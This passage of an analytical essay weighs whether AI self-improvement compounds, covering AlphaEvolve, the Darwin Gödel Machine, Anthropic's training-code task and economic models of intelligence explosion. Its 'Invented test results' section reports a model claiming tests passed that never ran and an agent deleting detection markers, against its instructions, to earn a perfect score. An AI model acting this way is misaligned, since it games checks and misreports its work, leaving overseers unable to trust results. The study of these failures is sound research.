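An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would choose a problem with a trusted test that takes a week, such as a laboratory measurement, and a quick substitute for that test. They would run the same search against the substitute for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. A laboratory would then run the real test on the ten best candidates from each search, ten chosen at random and ten chosen by experts, without knowing which were which. Ten sets of equipment could finish these 50 tests in five weeks.

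The optimists would be largely right about slow and expensive problems if the longest search produced the best candidates across several fields with different kinds of substitute. The sceptics would be largely right if real quality levelled off or fell while the substitute's score kept rising. Comparing the search's candidates with the random ones would show whether the substitute helps at all, and comparing them with the experts' choices would show whether it is worth building.

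## Whether the improvements compound

Some of the work of building AI systems is easy to check. A computer can time a piece of training code and compare its output with the old version's, so program search can work on the software that produces the next language model. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Google's Gemini models, has done this for Gemini. If better models improve the search and the search helps produce better models, the gains could compound.

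### Three meanings of self-improvement

People call at least three different things self-improvement:

- **Better outputs from a fixed model.** The programs in the database improve, while the model that writes them stays the same. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work this way, and when a search ends, the model is no better at the next problem.
- **Cheaper training of the next model.** The search finds faster code or better hardware designs, so the developer can train the same model for less, or a larger one for the same money.
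- **A better improver.** The system changes the part of itself that makes improvements, so later improvements come more easily.

"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. In a July 2026 note for METR, two researchers point out that some people use it for any feedback from a model's abilities to later models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress accelerate, or for AI development that runs without people.

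### Google's own software and chips

AlphaEvolve's clearest contribution to reducing training time is a faster kernel for multiplying matrices. The kernel splits each large multiplication into blocks called tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and the design of the chip. Engineers used to choose the size by running a slow search for every new shape or writing a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule, and the evaluator timed the kernel on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

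Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. They report an average speed-up of 23% over the experts' rule and a 1% cut in Gemini's total training time. They don't give separate speed-ups for the two halves, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 23% carried over to new shapes. But Google now uses the new rule in production, and the work took days instead of several months.

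AlphaEvolve also made one attention kernel 32% faster, and the steps before and after it 15% faster. Attention is the central operation in most language models. The search edited code that a compiler had already optimised heavily, and the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed the final version was correct for every input. The kernel belongs to a model already in use, so the gain speeds up running the model, not training it.

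The chip result is weaker. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, and the chip's designers confirmed that the change was correct. However, tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the finished chip probably gained nothing.

All these figures come from Google, which also reports that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovers 0.7% of data-centre capacity. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months.

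### What 1% a round adds up to

Suppose each round of this loop cuts training time by another 1%. After n rounds, the remaining share of the original time is 0.99ⁿ, which reaches one half when

`n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69`

If a round takes three months, halving the training time takes about 17 years. The answer changes completely if the gains shrink or grow:

| Saving in each round, starting at 1% | Rounds to halve training time | Time at three months a round |
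|---|---|---|
| 10% smaller than the last | never (the total stops at about 9.5%) | never |
| always 1% | 69 | 17 years |
| 10% larger than the last | 22 | 5.5 years |

The gains may not stay equal. If a 23% speed-up of the matrix kernel saved 1% of training time, the kernel accounted for only about 4% to 5% of that time, so even a kernel that ran instantly could have saved no more than that. Saving another 1% from the same kernel would need a larger speed-up than the first, and the search would soon have to move on to other code.

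Hardware also sets a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. New chips and new model designs give a search new code to optimize, but part of that optimization only restores the efficiency that the old code had on the old chips.

Other parts of AI development have much more room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. A gain of 1% every three months is small by comparison, so AlphaEvolve would have to find much larger improvements to change the overall pace.

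The loop could also get faster. If each three-month round took 1% less time than the one before and still cut training time by 1%, infinitely many rounds would fit into 25 years, and training time would fall to zero. Some people have this kind of mathematics in mind when they talk about an intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time. A real loop wouldn't behave like this, because much of each round probably goes to testing, deployment and other work that faster training doesn't shorten.

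### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A 1% cut in training time doesn't make AlphaEvolve any better at finding further cuts. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a system that gets better at improving itself. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI systems, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a benchmark instead.

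It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as prompts, tools and a workflow. The agent can edit this code but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent's logs from the benchmark go to a model, which suggests one new feature.
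3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

In Zhang and colleagues' system, the same agent solves coding tasks and rewrites itself. They assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at self-improvement, because editing its own code is a coding task.

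After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The best agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, made several attempts at each task, and used a model to choose among them. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain almost a third smaller.

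SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws, and in February 2026 OpenAI said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that the tests for many of the problems it checked rejected correct solutions. These flaws make the 50% score hard to interpret, but they matter less for the rise from 20%, because both agents used the same model and were tested on the same benchmark.

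The improvements also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent 59.5%. The improvements carried over less evenly between benchmarks. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%, but the agent evolved on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

### Whether it got better at improving itself

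The agents could score higher on coding without becoming better at making improvements, so the most useful evidence comes from a version of the system in which the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made every change. This version improved at first and then quickly slowed, while the full system kept improving. Better agents therefore seem to have made better changes, which is the kind of feedback that compounding requires.

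The experiment doesn't show that progress accelerated, though. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and was expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer one would keep improving. The language model also never changed, which limits what better tools and workflows can achieve.

People also set fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The rules mattered, because a version that kept no archive and always built on its latest agent did worse. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

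Other systems avoid some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on clades (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). This measure is closer to the right target, because a good improver may score poorly itself but have excellent descendants.

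### Invented test results

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When given very long input, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's reply as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect when the model imitated a tool instead of using it, the researchers had the agent's code record special markers whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 2 points, 1 for showing no sign of imitation and 1 more for using tools every time.

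One agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original code. It removed the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results without the checker detecting them. The researchers had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

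An exploit can spread in any program search, but here it would also become part of the system that makes the improvements. Later agents would inherit the damaged check along with the rest of the code.

### Teaching the model what the search found

Novikov and colleagues suggest carrying the gains from one search over to the next by distilling the results into the next generation of models. In distillation, a developer trains a model to produce directly what an earlier model could reach only with a long search. The next search would then start from a stronger model, which they think would probably improve AlphaEvolve too.

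DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess and Go in a similar way. It searched for good moves, trained its neural network to predict the moves the search selected, then searched again with the better network. But a game gives an exact result and unlimited new positions. A program search produces thousands of programs for one problem, and learning to write them may not help much with a different problem. Novikov and colleagues report no experiment testing whether it does.

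TTT-Discover already trains its model during a search, but only on the problem at hand. Novikov and colleagues mention work by Surina and others that combines evolution with reinforcement learning, and say this idea needs more investigation at AlphaEvolve's scale. To show compounding, a team would have to train a model on the results of many searches and then test it on problems it hadn't seen.

There is some evidence that a better model would improve the search. Working on Zarankiewicz grids, Bhan and colleagues found that cheap models could design a decent program, but getting close to the proven limits took stronger ones. But they used the stronger model only in later phases, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

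If some of the winning programs exploited flaws in their evaluators, distillation could also teach a model to look for such flaws. A developer would have to check the programs much more carefully before training on them than before using one once.

### Speeding up code that trains a model

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported much larger gains on a scored problem. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

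This task closely resembles program search. People fix the goal and the checks in advance, and the model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. If Anthropic's figures are right, the result is strong evidence that newer models are better at this kind of work.

The rise from 3 to 52 is much weaker evidence that improvements compound. Every model starts from the same code, and Anthropic doesn't say that the faster code helped to train the next model. Newer models also benefit from more computing, more data and the work of many people, so the rise can't all come from Claude improving its own development. The starting code also had a lot of room for improvement, since a person could make it 4 times as fast in a day. Google's engineers had already tuned the Gemini kernel by hand, and AlphaEvolve found a 23% speedup there.

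Anthropic's other figures are also self-reported. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It says people are still better at choosing problems and deciding which results to trust.

Anthropic argues that gains could compound even if models never learn to choose good problems. It says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this, so each person can direct far more work. But if people can't review the work as fast as Claude produces it, review will limit the pace.

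In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. This is compatible with a 52-fold speed-up on one task. If that task takes up a tenth of a project's time, the speed-up shortens the whole project by less than 10%.

### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR, try to work out when AI progress would accelerate by itself. In their basic model, AI research improves algorithmic efficiency, which makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up research. They measure each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The total strength of the feedback is

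`E = a + b × c`

where a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. If ideas become much harder to find as research advances, a is low.

Progress accelerates without extra staff or computing only if E is greater than 1. If E is 0.5, doubling efficiency makes new improvements arrive 1.41 times as fast. But the system they add to is already twice as efficient, so its percentage growth rate falls by 29%. If E is 1.2, improvements arrive 2.3 times as fast and the growth rate rises by 15%.

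To estimate the real strength, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which tracks how capable AI models are. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has made it about 9% more productive since the first coding agents appeared, and say this figure has been rising.

So the loop has roughly 60% of the strength it needs. That would still be important. If each gain led to another gain 60% as large, the total effect would be

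`1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5`

times the original gain. Progress could therefore become much faster than it would be without AI's help, but it would still depend on growing supplies of people and computing.

The 9% is a rough estimate based partly on how much engineers say AI helps them, which they may overestimate. In their METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the paper's calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

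In the model, a strong loop could also fade if AI speeds up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Suppose two parts of training each cost $50, and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Cutting that part's cost by a factor of ten lowers the total from $100 to $55, but a second such cut lowers it only to $50.50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help less with designing new architectures than with tasks such as making a model cheaper to run, because architectures cost more to test.

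*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a much more dramatic result under different assumptions, including feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This is not evidence that full automation is close. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers, so the results differ more because of their assumptions than because of opposing schools of thought.

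### An experiment that could settle it

On the stronger reading, compounding has begun but is still weak. Gemini helped to speed up its own training, better agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine made better changes, and newer models can optimise training code far better than models from a year earlier. If each of these effects keeps getting stronger, today's small gains are a poor basis for predicting later ones.

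On the weaker reading, these are separate savings that happen to involve AI. The kernel can't get much faster, the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its model, and Anthropic's speed-up task starts from the same code each time. Models may keep improving mainly because companies spend more on them.

The evidence so far fits the weaker reading better, since nobody has shown a system whose gains grow from one round to the next while its resources stay the same. The stronger reading could still be right, because few experiments have run long enough to tell.

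A company with its own models could test this directly by running two searches on identical copies of its training code. In one, each new version of the system would replace the last and could use everything earlier versions had learned. In the other, the first version would run the whole search. Both would get the same computing budget in every round and no extra staff, and a separate team would test each saving in a full training run.

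If the savings in the first search stayed level or grew over ten rounds while those in the second shrank, the system would be getting better at improving itself. If both shrank at the same rate, newer versions would be adding little. The company would also have to keep outside improvements, such as a new model trained with ten times the computing, out of the first search, or it would be measuring the effect of its own spending.

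Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures that would help answer the same question for the whole industry. They want to know how fast algorithms are improving, how companies divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no public data on how much computing power AI companies use to run models for research. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether faster progress comes from a stronger feedback loop or a bigger budget.
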